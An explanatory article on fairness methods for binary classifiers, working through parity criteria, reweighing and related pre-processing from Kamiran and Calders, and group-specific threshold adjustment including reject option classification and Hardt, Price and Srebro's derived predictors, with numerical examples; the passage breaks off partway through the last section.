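# Reweighing and threshold adjustment as fairness methods for classifiers

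## Scores, thresholds and measures of parity between groups

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to identify loan applicants who will probably repay, employers use them to shortlist candidates, and some American courts use them to estimate which defendants will be arrested again. Classifiers learn from past cases, and the resulting decisions often differ between women and men, or between Black and White applicants. Reweighing and threshold adjustment are two methods for reducing these differences. Reweighing changes how much each past case counts during training, so that group membership and outcome are statistically independent in the data the classifier learns from. Threshold adjustment leaves the trained classifier as it is and changes the score that members of each group must reach. Both methods grew out of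 discrimination-aware data mining, a research field that began with and takes its name from a 2008 paper by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini.

In this literature, a group is a set of people who share a value of a protected characteristic. A characteristic is protected if the law forbids discrimination based on it, as with sex or ethnicity. Arguments about both methods depend on a few quantities that come from counting people. The quantities are easier to calculate than to name, and Caton and Haas (2020) note in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, that researchers use the names inconsistently.

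### From features to a decision

A person's features are the recorded facts about them, such as income, credit history or years of schooling. A learning algorithm fits a function to past cases with known outcomes. The function turns a person's features into a score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of a positive outcome (in lending, for example, that the applicant will repay). People who score at or above a threshold receive the positive decision, and the rest do not.

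The guide to the software library scikit-learn, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, uses a weather forecast to distinguish prediction from decision. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, but the decision to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Two people with the same forecast can therefore sensibly decide differently.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a wrong acceptance costs c₁ and a wrong rejection costs c₂, accepting someone with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c₁, and rejecting them has an expected cost of s × c₂. Accepting therefore has the lower expected cost when s is above c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If both mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 0.5. That is also scikit-learn's default, though another page of its guide, *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*,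 warns that it may not suit the task. In lending, for example, the two costs differ. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, assumes for illustration that a bad loan loses the lender six times what a good loan earns, which gives a threshold of 6/7, or about 0.86.

Models that predict default or re-arrest commonly label the bad outcome "positive", which reverses the meaning of false positives and false negatives and causes much confusion. In the example population below, a positive decision is one people want, such as a loan.

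### An example population

In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a classifier has given everyone one of four scores. The scores are accurate in the sense that, in each group, exactly 60% of the people who score 0.6 turn out positive, and likewise for the other three scores.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: positive cases | Group B: people | Group B: positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
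| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 400 |

Statisticians call this property calibration. Write S for the score, G for the group and Y for the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative), and read the vertical bar as "among cases where". A score is calibrated within groups if, for every score s and every group g,

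P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

A calibrated score of 0.6 describes the people who received it as a group, not any one applicant. Ordinary training also tends to produce calibration within groups, provided that the features reveal group membership in some way, because it pushes scores towards the true frequencies. In *Classification*, a standard model that predicted income from US census data with no fairness constraint was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

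If a single threshold of 0.5 applies to everybody, 600 people in group A and 300 in group B receive the positive decision, because they score 0.6 or 0.8. Comparing decisions with outcomes gives four counts for each group, which make up its confusion matrix. The percentages in the table below are ratios of those counts.

| Measure | How to count it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | positive cases accepted | 420 | 200 |
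| False positives | negative cases accepted | 180 | 100 |
| False negatives | positive cases rejected | 120 | 200 |
| True negatives | negative cases rejected | 280 | 500 |
| Base rate | positive cases ÷ everyone | 54% | 40% |
| Selection rate | people accepted ÷ everyone | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ positive cases | 77.8% | 50% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ negative cases | 39.1% | 16.7% |
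| Precision | true positives ÷ people accepted | 70% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ everyone | 70% | 70% |

The classifier is equally accurate in the two groups, which meets one of the fairness criteria that Caton and Haas list. It makes 300 errors in each group, but the kinds of error differ. Group A has 180 wrong acceptances and 120 wrong rejections, and group B has 100 wrong acceptances and 200 wrong rejections. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

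Precision also differs slightly between the groups, even though the scores are calibrated, because the mix of scores above the threshold differs. Half of the accepted people in group A scored 0.8, compared with a third in group B. The table is a counterexample to the claim in Stanford MSE 125's lecture notes, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, that a score calibrated within groups has equal precision at every threshold.

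### Three parity criteria

A parity criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. Researchers on educational testing worked with criteria closely related to today's in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists have since proposed dozens. *FairRF* (2026), a study of methods for reducing bias in software, names three as the most widely adopted: demographic parity (also called statistical parity), equal opportunity, and average odds, a graded version of equalized odds. In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means a person receives the positive decision.

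Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The example fails demographic parity, with acceptance rates of 60% and 30%. Auditors report the failure as either a difference (30 percentage points) or a ratio (0.5). Many use 0.8 as a benchmark for the ratio, following a rule of thumb in US employment practice. One argument for demographic parity is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is being allocated. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, an employer could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ. In the example population, a perfect classifier would accept 54% of group A and 40% of group B.

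Their alternative looks only at people whose outcome is positive. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

In lending, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. The example fails this criterion too, because people who would repay have a 77.8% chance of acceptance in group A and 50% in group B.

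Equalized odds adds the matching condition for negative cases, so that both the true positive rates and the false positive rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The example fails equalized odds because both the true positive rates and the false positive rates (39.1% and 16.7%) differ between the groups. The average odds difference is the mean of these two gaps, about 25 points here.

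Moving the common threshold does not achieve parity on any of the three measures unless the threshold accepts everyone or no one. At 0.7 the selection rates are 30% and 10%, and at 0.3 they are 80% and 60%. Both error rates also differ between the groups at these thresholds.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are also open to criticism because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Re-arrest, for example, depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. If recorded outcomes misstate true outcomes more for one group than for another (label bias), true positive rates that are equal on the recorded outcomes may be unequal on the true ones. *Classification* accepts this objection but notes that it applies to any model trained on such outcomes, and suggests that the right response may be to suspend the use of machine learning in those cases. A second objection is that the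 most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing them makes predictions worse for someone. Defenders answer that the criterion at least shows who bears the burden of the errors. Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts two independent proofs that the two are incompatible when base rates differ, except in special cases.

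In practice, all these rates are estimated from samples, and estimates from small samples are noisy. If an auditor draws 50 people from each of two groups whose true selection rate is 30%, a gap of ten percentage points or more will appear by chance in about one audit in three. For this reason, Ferrara argues against comparing a single measured gap with a fixed limit and proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

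### Why deleting the group column leaves the gap

Deleting the column that records sex or ethnicity, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee equal selection rates. They call a decision rule attribute-blind if a person's group is not an input at decision time, and attribute-aware if it is. The selection rates in the example population could come from an attribute-blind rule. The scores might be based on income and credit history alone, with the same threshold for everyone, and group A would still have twice the selection rate of the other group because more of its members have features associated with repayment.

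Features can also serve as proxies, standing in for the group itself. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave redlining as a well-known form of discrimination based on "redundant encoding". Redlining is the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because most residents are people of colour or poor. In their survey, Caton and Haas list occupation, working hours and university faculty as possible proxies for gender, and ZIP code for race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tested the Adult data, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, and found that its "relationship" column directly reveals a person's sex through the values "husband" and "wife".

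Weak proxies add up, so deleting only the obvious ones is not enough. *Classification* illustrates this with features that follow a bell curve in both groups, with slightly different averages. Suppose that the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, that the features are independent and that the groups are equally large. A program can then guess a person's group correctly 52% of the time from one feature, 69% from a hundred and 94% from a thousand. A browsing history easily contains a thousand such features. A model trained without the group column can then infer a person's group from the other columns, because doing so improves its predictions.

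Removing features correlated with a sensitive attribute does not always stop a model from predicting that attribute. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports that removing both the sensitive columns and the features correlated with them still left gender and race predictable. Sharma shows one way this can happen. In simulated data, members of one group clustered in a narrow range of a feature. They made up 91% of the people in the most revealing tenth of the data, compared with 20% overall, yet the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the proposed remedy, but the weakness of correlation as a screen follows from arithmetic. Removing even one feature can also make a model's predictions slightly worse. When Sharma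 dropped educational attainment from a model of Californian incomes, because low attainment pointed to one ethnic category, the chance that the model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 0.896 to 0.887.

The Stanford MSE 125 notes include a simulation of 5,000 borrowers in which the gap between the groups' average scores was wider when the model did not use group membership. The gap was 0.105 for a model that used the group, true repayment ability and a ZIP-code-like proxy, and 0.147 for a model that used only the proxy. Because the second model also lacked repayment ability, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of leaving out the group. Experiments on real datasets are better evidence, and Caton and Haas cite several in which leaving out the group column did not reduce discrimination.

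### Where to intervene

Fairness methods that do more than delete a column of data act at one of three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure (usually by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity the algorithm minimises), and post-processing changes the finished model's outputs. Reweighing is pre-processing and threshold adjustment is post-processing; *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses weights and thresholds as its examples of the two categories. According to Ferrara, pre-processing works with almost any learning algorithm but offers little guarantee about the accuracy that remains, while in-processing typically reaches the best balance of accuracy and parity but ties the method to a particular kind of model. Post-processing needs no retraining, so it suits a system that is already in service or was bought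 from a vendor who does not give access to its internals. *Classification* records the common objection that post-processing explicitly uses group membership by holding different groups to different thresholds.

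## Reweighing the training data, 2009 to 2012

*Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) introduced reweighing at a data-mining workshop in Miami in December 2009. The paper sought an accurate classifier whose predictions are statistically independent of one binary characteristic, such as sex, even though the outcomes in the training data are not. Two years later, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) tested reweighing and three other ways of changing the training data, mainly on census records. This article appeared in print in 2012, and software libraries still follow its version of reweighing.

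### The problem and its assumptions

Reweighing starts with past records that give each person's group and which of two outcomes they received, one of them desirable. Kamiran and Calders define discrimination as the selection rate of the favoured group minus that of the other group. A classifier free of discrimination in this sense satisfies demographic parity. Applying the same subtraction to the recorded outcomes gives the gap between the groups in the data.

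Kamiran and Calders describe three situations that call for such a classifier. In the first, an employment bureau wants to learn from its records which candidates companies hire, but the companies have favoured white men for senior posts. In the second, several researchers survey hospital patients with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher who covers Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, people in Eindhoven will wrongly appear more anxious in the data. In the third, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support varies with ethnicity, the bank could predict default more accurately by using ethnicity as a stand-in, which they regard as unethical and illegal.

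The recorded outcomes are wrong in the hospital survey and tainted in the hiring records, so closing the gap in those cases may bring predictions closer to the truth. In the mortgage case, the records are right, and closing the gap loses real information. Reweighing treats all three alike because its formula uses only group and recorded outcome, so someone who knows the data has to judge which situation applies.

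Kamiran and Calders also make three assumptions, which they call strong:

- The aim is the most accurate classifier with no gap, and accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes. They concede that this is debatable when the records are biased. Their defence is that any other yardstick requires a guess about which records are wrong, and would favour methods built on the same guess.
- Ideally, the classifier does not use a person's group when it decides. Using it could expose the decision-maker to claims of "reverse discrimination", and they find it contradictory to consult the group in order to make decisions independent of it.
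- The overall share of positive decisions stays close to the share in the data, since a bank has only so much money to lend and a university only so many places.

Because of the rule against using the group at decision time, Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use it only during training. In the same article, they studied classifiers that apply a different cut-off score to each group, and found that these lose less accuracy than changing decisions at random. They treated these classifiers only as a theoretical upper limit, because applying the cut-offs requires knowing each person's group.

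### Massaging, reweighing and sampling

Their worked example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Companies hired four of the men and two of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points in hiring rates. The scores in the table come from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each outcome. The last three columns show what each method does to each record; the preferential sampling column is the result of applying the published algorithm to these scores.

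| Applicant | Outcome | Score | Reweighing: weight | Massaging | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | hired | 0.98 | 0.75 | keep | keep |
| Man 2 | hired | 0.89 | 0.75 | keep | keep |
| Man 3 | hired | 0.98 | 0.75 | keep | keep |
| Man 4 | hired | 0.69 | 0.75 | relabel as rejected | drop |
| Man 5 | rejected | 0.30 | 2 | keep | duplicate |
| Woman 1 | rejected | 0.02 | 0.67 | keep | keep |
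| Woman 2 | rejected | 0.40 | 0.67 | relabel as hired | drop |
| Woman 3 | hired | 0.76 | 1.5 | keep | duplicate |
| Woman 4 | rejected | 0.02 | 0.67 | keep | keep |
| Woman 5 | hired | 0.93 | 1.5 | keep | keep |

Massaging changes recorded outcomes. A preliminary classifier, the ranker, scores everyone. The method then turns the highest-scoring rejected women into hired ones and the same number of the lowest-scoring hired men into rejected ones, so that the total number of hires stays the same. The number of pairs to relabel is

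M = gap × (number of men) × (number of women) ÷ (number of people).

In this example, the formula gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1 swap. After the swap, three of the five people in each group are labelled as hired, and the final classifier trains on the altered records. Kamiran and Calders choose people near the boundary between the two outcomes because relabelling them should harm accuracy least. They also call the method intrusive because it changes recorded outcomes to ones that never happened.

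Reweighing leaves every record as it is and gives it a weight. The weight for group g and outcome y is the frequency that one would expect if group and outcome were independent, divided by the frequency in the data:

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(G = g, Y = y).

Half of the applicants are women, and 60% of all applicants were hired. If hiring were independent of sex, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 for rejected women, 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 for hired men and 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 for rejected men. The two hired women now count as three people, as do the four hired men. The three rejected women count as two people, as does the one rejected man. Women and men therefore still have a total weight of five each, with 60% of it on hired people.

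Any learning algorithm that works by counting records can use these weights directly. For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders propose sampling the data to build a new dataset where each combination of group and outcome has its expected size. In a dataset of 40 people with 8 accepted and 12 rejected women, and 12 accepted and 8 rejected men, each combination should have 10 people. Uniform sampling, which is in effect a noisy version of reweighing, reaches these sizes by drawing people at random, with replacement, from each combination.

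Preferential sampling again trains a ranker, then duplicates and drops people starting with those closest to the decision boundary, because Kamiran and Calders suppose that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases. It drops the highest-scoring rejected women and the lowest-scoring accepted men, and duplicates the lowest-scoring accepted women and the highest-scoring rejected men. Among the ten applicants, it drops Man 4 and Woman 2, the same two people whose outcomes massaging would change.

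### How weights act as thresholds

The weights make group and outcome independent in the training data, in the hope that a classifier trained on that data will also make decisions independent of group. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an experimental comparison of fair classifiers, explains that this step assumes predictions come reasonably close to the recorded outcomes, so if the outcomes are independent of group, the predictions probably will be too.

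Take an ideal learner that has unlimited data and can tell the groups apart. Among people in one group who have the same features, a share p is positive. If positive cases in the group have weight w₁ and negative cases have weight w₀, the learner sees a positive weight of w₁ × p and a negative weight of w₀ × (1 − p). It predicts the positive outcome when the positive weight is at least as large, which means

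p ≥ w₀ / (w₀ + w₁).

The weights move the group's threshold from 0.5 to w₀ / (w₀ + w₁). This is the cost formula for setting a threshold, c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), with the weight on negative cases, w₀, as the cost of a wrong acceptance and the weight on positive cases, w₁, as the cost of a wrong rejection. Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as an instance of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors count for more than others. The calculation does not apply directly to neural networks large enough to fit every training case.

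For the ten applicants, the effective threshold is 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.5), or 0.31, for women and 2 / (2 + 0.75), or 0.73, for men. If the naive Bayes scores were the true probabilities, the classifier would accept three women and three men at these thresholds, which is exact parity. Only the decisions on Man 4 and Woman 2 differ from those at a common threshold of 0.5.

The example population with groups A and B, whose base rates are 54% and 40%, turns out differently.

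| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on positive cases | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Weight on negative cases | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| Positive share of the weighted data | 47% | 47% |
| Effective threshold | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Selection rate before reweighing | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate after reweighing | 60% | 30% |

Reweighing balances the data perfectly but changes no decisions, because everyone's original score is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and only scores between 0.43 and 0.57 could cross the 0.5 cutoff. The ideal learner's average score falls from 0.54 to 0.48 in group A and rises from 0.40 to 0.46 in group B, but someone in group B whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.47 is still below 0.5. The gap in selection rates doesn't come only from applying the classifier to unweighted people, since the rates still differ, at 57% and 32%, when each person counts according to their weight.

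The formula uses only base rates, while the thresholds that would produce parity depend on how scores are spread within each group. If the features reveal nothing about the outcome beyond what group membership does, everyone in a group has the same score, and reweighing produces parity by making the two groups' scores equal. If the features predict the outcome perfectly, every score is 0 or 1, so reweighing cannot change any decision and the whole gap remains. Real data lie between these extremes. In simulations by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, reweighing narrowed the gap in selection rates, partly by lowering the selection rate of the group with the higher base rate. The inventors of reweighing knew that some of the gap can remain. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) wrote that pre-processing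 gives "no guarantee" about the discrimination left in the final classifier.

Different weights can reduce the gap further. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) studied the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within a chosen limit. They proved that an ideal learner finds it by ordinary training if the share of each combination of group and outcome in the data is first adjusted by the right amount. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) had suggested deriving the best weights from the best thresholds. In group B of the example, Kamiran and Calders's formula makes a positive case count 1.33 times as much as a negative one. Raising that ratio to just over 1.5 would bring the effective threshold below 0.4 and the selection rate up to 60%, equal to group A's. It would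 also raise the overall selection rate from 45% to 60%, which breaks the assumption that the number of positive decisions stays about the same.

A classifier that may not use the group at decision time cannot directly apply a separate threshold to each group. For people with the same features, it blends the two groups' weights according to how many of those people belong to each. If group makes no further difference to the outcome once the features are known, the effective threshold in the example population is about 0.50 where the features fit both groups equally well, and about 0.54 where 80% of the people with those features are in group A. An attribute-blind classifier can therefore shift its threshold between groups only as far as the features reveal who belongs to which, so reweighing without the group column relies on the same proxies that make deleting that column ineffective.

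### The experiments

Kamiran and Calders reported results on three main datasets. Census Income, also called the Adult data, has 48,842 records, 32,650 for men and 16,192 for women, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among men. From the Dutch census of 2001, they kept 60,420 records and predicted who has a prestigious occupation, again with sex as the protected characteristic. Communities and Crimes covers 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict which ones have a high rate of violent crime, and the two groups were communities with a larger and a smaller share of Black residents.

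They combined five kinds of pre-processing (massaging with two different rankers, reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling) with five learners: a decision tree, naive Bayes, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the outcomes of the one, three or seven most similar past cases. They evaluated every combination with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They pre-processed only the training parts, so the test records kept their original outcomes and frequencies. They ran everything twice, once with the group available at decision time and once without it.

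A preliminary experiment compared the selection-rate gap of an ordinary decision tree with and without the group column, to test whether deleting the column would be enough. The table also includes German Credit, a small set of loan records in which the creditworthiness rating varies with age.

| Dataset | Gap with the group column | Gap without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
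| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. Kamiran and colleagues explain that in the German data, other columns such as home ownership predict age well. Deletion made little difference in three of the four datasets, and on Census Income the gap grew slightly. On the Dutch data, deletion removed about half of the gap. They say only that deleting the column does not always remove the discrimination.

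Their most detailed result is for preferential sampling. On Census Income, it cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. In these runs the tree could use sex when deciding, but the results were much the same when it could not. For a tree that could not use sex, Kamiran and colleagues later reported that pre-processing cut the gap from 16.65% to 3.32% and lowered accuracy from 86.01% to 84.44%. With the seven-neighbour classifier, also without sex at decision time, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93% to 0.11%.

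Only about a quarter of the people in Census Income are high earners, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time and would have no gap at all. The loss of under two points of accuracy cut the tree's advantage over that program from about ten points to about eight. However, the test records contain whatever bias the training records do. If some of the gap reflects unfair pay, part of the measured loss is only disagreement with outcomes that the bank or employer would not want to reproduce. Kamiran and Calders also derived how much accuracy an idealised classifier must lose for each point of reduction in the gap.

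On Census Income, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of a small gap and high accuracy. Reweighing kept accuracy high but removed less of the gap. Kamiran and Calders say that reweighing and uniform sampling performed reasonably but fell behind massaging. The threshold calculation suggests that reweighing removed less of the gap because it spreads its effect over everyone with the same group and outcome, including people whose scores are so high or so low that no plausible weight would change the decision. Massaging and preferential sampling make all of their changes near the boundary, where decisions can flip.

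The choice of learner also mattered. In a separate experiment with massaging, Kamiran and Calders varied the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. More neighbours make the classifier more stable, meaning that a few altered records affect it less. Both accuracy and the remaining gap rose with the number of neighbours. Kamiran and Calders recommend an unstable learner to someone who mainly wants a small gap, and a stable one to someone who mainly wants accuracy. Because the final gap depends on the learner, a designer has to measure it on the trained classifier's decisions rather than on the pre-processed data.

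### Later versions

Reweighing nevertheless became the standard version, probably because it is the simplest: it needs no ranker, has no settings to tune, and leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. AIF360, an open-source library of fairness methods, calculates one weight for each combination of group and label and assigns it to the matching records. *fairmodels* (2021), an R package, offers the same weights along with uniform and preferential sampling.

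Later work showed that the weights also help when one group's positive or negative cases are missing from the data, because they count the remaining cases more heavily. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) proves that the reweighed training loss stays within fixed bounds of the loss on the complete population, even when very few of those cases remain. This helps explain why the accuracy of reweighed classifiers held steady in that study as more records were removed.

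Kamiran and Calders' method handles only one characteristic with two values, so it can miss a disadvantage that affects Black women but not white women. Kamiran and colleagues warned that closing a gap between the sexes may open one between age groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) handles several characteristics at once by giving each case its own penalty for errors, whereas reweighing gives the same weight to every case with the same combination of group and label. Kamiran and Calders also thought that requiring equal selection rates was often too strict. They wrote that if more men than women have caused several car accidents, an insurer may fairly turn away more men on that ground.

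Another extension handles outcomes that are quantities, such as the size of a loan. Reweighing has to count the people in each combination of group and outcome, but an exact loan amount may never occur twice. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the counts with density estimates, which measure how concentrated the data are around a value. The method also accepts continuous characteristics such as age, and for ordinary classification it gives the same weights as Kamiran and Calders's method.

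Kamiran and Calders wanted demographic parity, while Xi and Yu want separation, the general form of equalized odds. Xi and Yu prove that their weights guarantee separation in the training data under an independence assumption. The two aims are compatible in the reweighed data because base rates are equal there. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups of the example population. It accepts 48.8% of each group in the reweighed data, but 51.6% of group A and 46% of group B without the weights. Removing the weights doesn't change the error rates, because everyone with the same group and outcome has the same weight, but it restores the original difference in base rates.

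## Setting separate thresholds for groups, 2010 to 2016

Reweighing sets its weights from the base rates before training and does not correct any gap that remains in the trained classifier's decisions. A designer can also check those decisions after training and adjust each group's threshold until the selection rates match. Calders and Verwer (2010) did this early on in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, although they described it as changing a probability inside the model.

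### Adjusting naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier starts with a prior, the expected share of positive cases, and updates it feature by feature. Calders and Verwer proposed three ways to make its decisions independent of group. The first changes the probability of a positive decision. The second trains a separate model for each group and balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased outcome and estimates it from the data.

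Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, found that the two-model version struck a better balance between accuracy and parity than its rivals. It counts the positive and negative cases in each group, uses the counts to set the group's prior, and then repeats these steps:

1. Classify the training data and measure the gap in selection rates. Stop if the gap has closed.
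2. If the model accepts fewer people than there are positive cases in the data, shift a small amount from the negative to the positive count of the disadvantaged group.
3. Otherwise, shift a small amount from the positive to the negative count of the favoured group.
4. Recalculate the priors and start again.

Each shift equals 1% of a count from the other group. Choosing between steps 2 and 3 keeps the total number of acceptances close to the number of positive cases in the data. The match is not exact because the procedure stops as soon as the gap between the groups closes. The altered counts affect only the priors, and no individual's record changes.

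Changing a group's prior has the same effect as changing its threshold. This is easiest to see with odds, where a probability of 0.4 is 2:3. In naive Bayes, a person's odds are the prior odds multiplied by a factor that depends on their features. If group B in the example population has a prior of 40% and the designer raises it to 50%, the prior odds rise from 2:3 to 1:1, and everyone's odds in the group become 1.5 times as high. A person who scored 0.4 now scores 0.5 and qualifies. Raising the prior to 50% therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Kamishima and colleagues take this equivalence from a 2001 theorem by Elkan on cost-sensitive learning, and Kamiran and colleagues, in their 2013 overview, listed the naive Bayes method under "adjusting thresholds".

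The same arithmetic connects this method to reweighing. If both groups get the overall base rate of 47% as their prior, the thresholds become 0.57 for group A and 0.43 for group B. Reweighing produced the same thresholds, which left the selection rates at 60% and 30%. Kamishima and colleagues explain that equal priors can fail because they make group and outcome independent inside the model. This independence would carry over to the decisions if the model fitted the data perfectly and the classifier accepted each person with a probability equal to their score, but real classifiers accept everyone above a threshold and no one below it. Calders and Verwer's procedure avoids the problem by measuring the gap in the actual decisions at every round. When Kamishima and colleagues altered two other fairness methods to do the same, the decisions of both became much closer to parity.

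### Cut-offs and the reject option

Kamiran and Calders had studied the simplest version of the idea, one cut-off score for each group, and found that it reduced accuracy less than reversing decisions at random. With random reversals, each point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by the same amount. Adjusting the cut-offs lowers accuracy only a little at first, because it changes the classifier's least confident decisions first. In the example population, reversing decisions at random until both groups have a selection rate of 45% lowers accuracy from 70% to about 64%. Cut-offs that equalize the selection rates lower it only to 67%.

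Kamiran and Calders had declined to use separate cut-offs for groups because these require knowing each person's group. Kamiran dropped that restriction in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification* (2012), where he, Karim and Zhang introduced reject option classification, which uses the group at decision time.

The name comes from an older technique in which a classifier declines to label cases that are too uncertain. Here the uncertain cases are those with scores in a band around 0.5, from 1 − θ to θ, where θ is a number between 0.5 and 1. The method accepts everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group, rejects everyone in it from the favoured group, and leaves all other decisions unchanged. The result is the same as setting a threshold of 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for the favoured one. With θ at 0.65, this amounts to treating a wrongful rejection in the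 disadvantaged group as 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, and reversing that ratio for the favoured group.

In the example population, θ = 0.65 gives a band that includes the scores 0.4 and 0.6. Group A then keeps only its 300 people who score 0.8, while group B gains 300 people who score 0.4. Group A's selection rate falls from 60% to 30% and group B's rises from 30% to 60%, so the gap is the same size but reversed, and accuracy drops to 64%. A band too narrow to include 0.4 and 0.6 changes no decisions, and one wide enough to include 0.2 and 0.8 accepts all of group B and none of group A. Large jumps are unavoidable with only four scores, but the method is also inflexible because one setting moves both thresholds by the same distance.

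The version in AIF360 lets the centre of the band move. By default it searches 100 centres between 0.01 and 0.99, each with 50 band widths, for a gap between the groups of no more than five percentage points. A narrow band centred on 0.6 would bring both groups to 30%, with an accuracy of 67%.

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, later gave a reason for changing decisions only near the boundary. They imagine a decision-maker who scores each applicant on merit, then adds a fixed bonus for members of the favoured group and subtracts the same amount for everyone else. This adjustment cannot change the outcome for someone with very high or very low merit, so the biased decisions must lie close to the boundary. They suggest estimating the width of the band around the boundary from unbiased data, if any exist,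 or asking an expert.

This fits records of hiring or admissions, where a person made the decision that the classifier learns to imitate, but it fits loan repayment much less well. Repayment is not a decision someone made about the applicant, so a score of 0.45 is no sign that the applicant was once treated unfairly, and the band is then just where reversing decisions reduces accuracy least.

### Hardt, Price and Srebro's method

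All of these methods aim at equal selection rates. Hardt and colleagues kept the separate thresholds but changed the aim to equal opportunity or equalized odds. One of their objections to demographic parity was that an employer could meet it while choosing carelessly within one group. This can also happen unintentionally, when a classifier was trained on few examples from one group and can't distinguish that group's strong candidates from its weak ones. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect classifier, so meeting them sacrifices less accuracy as predictions improve.

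Their method turns any existing score or decision into what they call a derived predictor, a rule that uses only that score or decision and the person's group, and may also include a random draw. Setting it up requires counts of how often each combination of score, group and outcome occurs in past data, but not the features, the training procedure or the individual records.

If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions, the derived rule consists of four probabilities. Each of the two groups has one probability for accepting someone the classifier accepted and another for accepting someone it rejected. The true and false positive rates and the expected loss from errors are all linear in these probabilities. Finding the rule that satisfies equalized odds with the lowest expected loss is therefore a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

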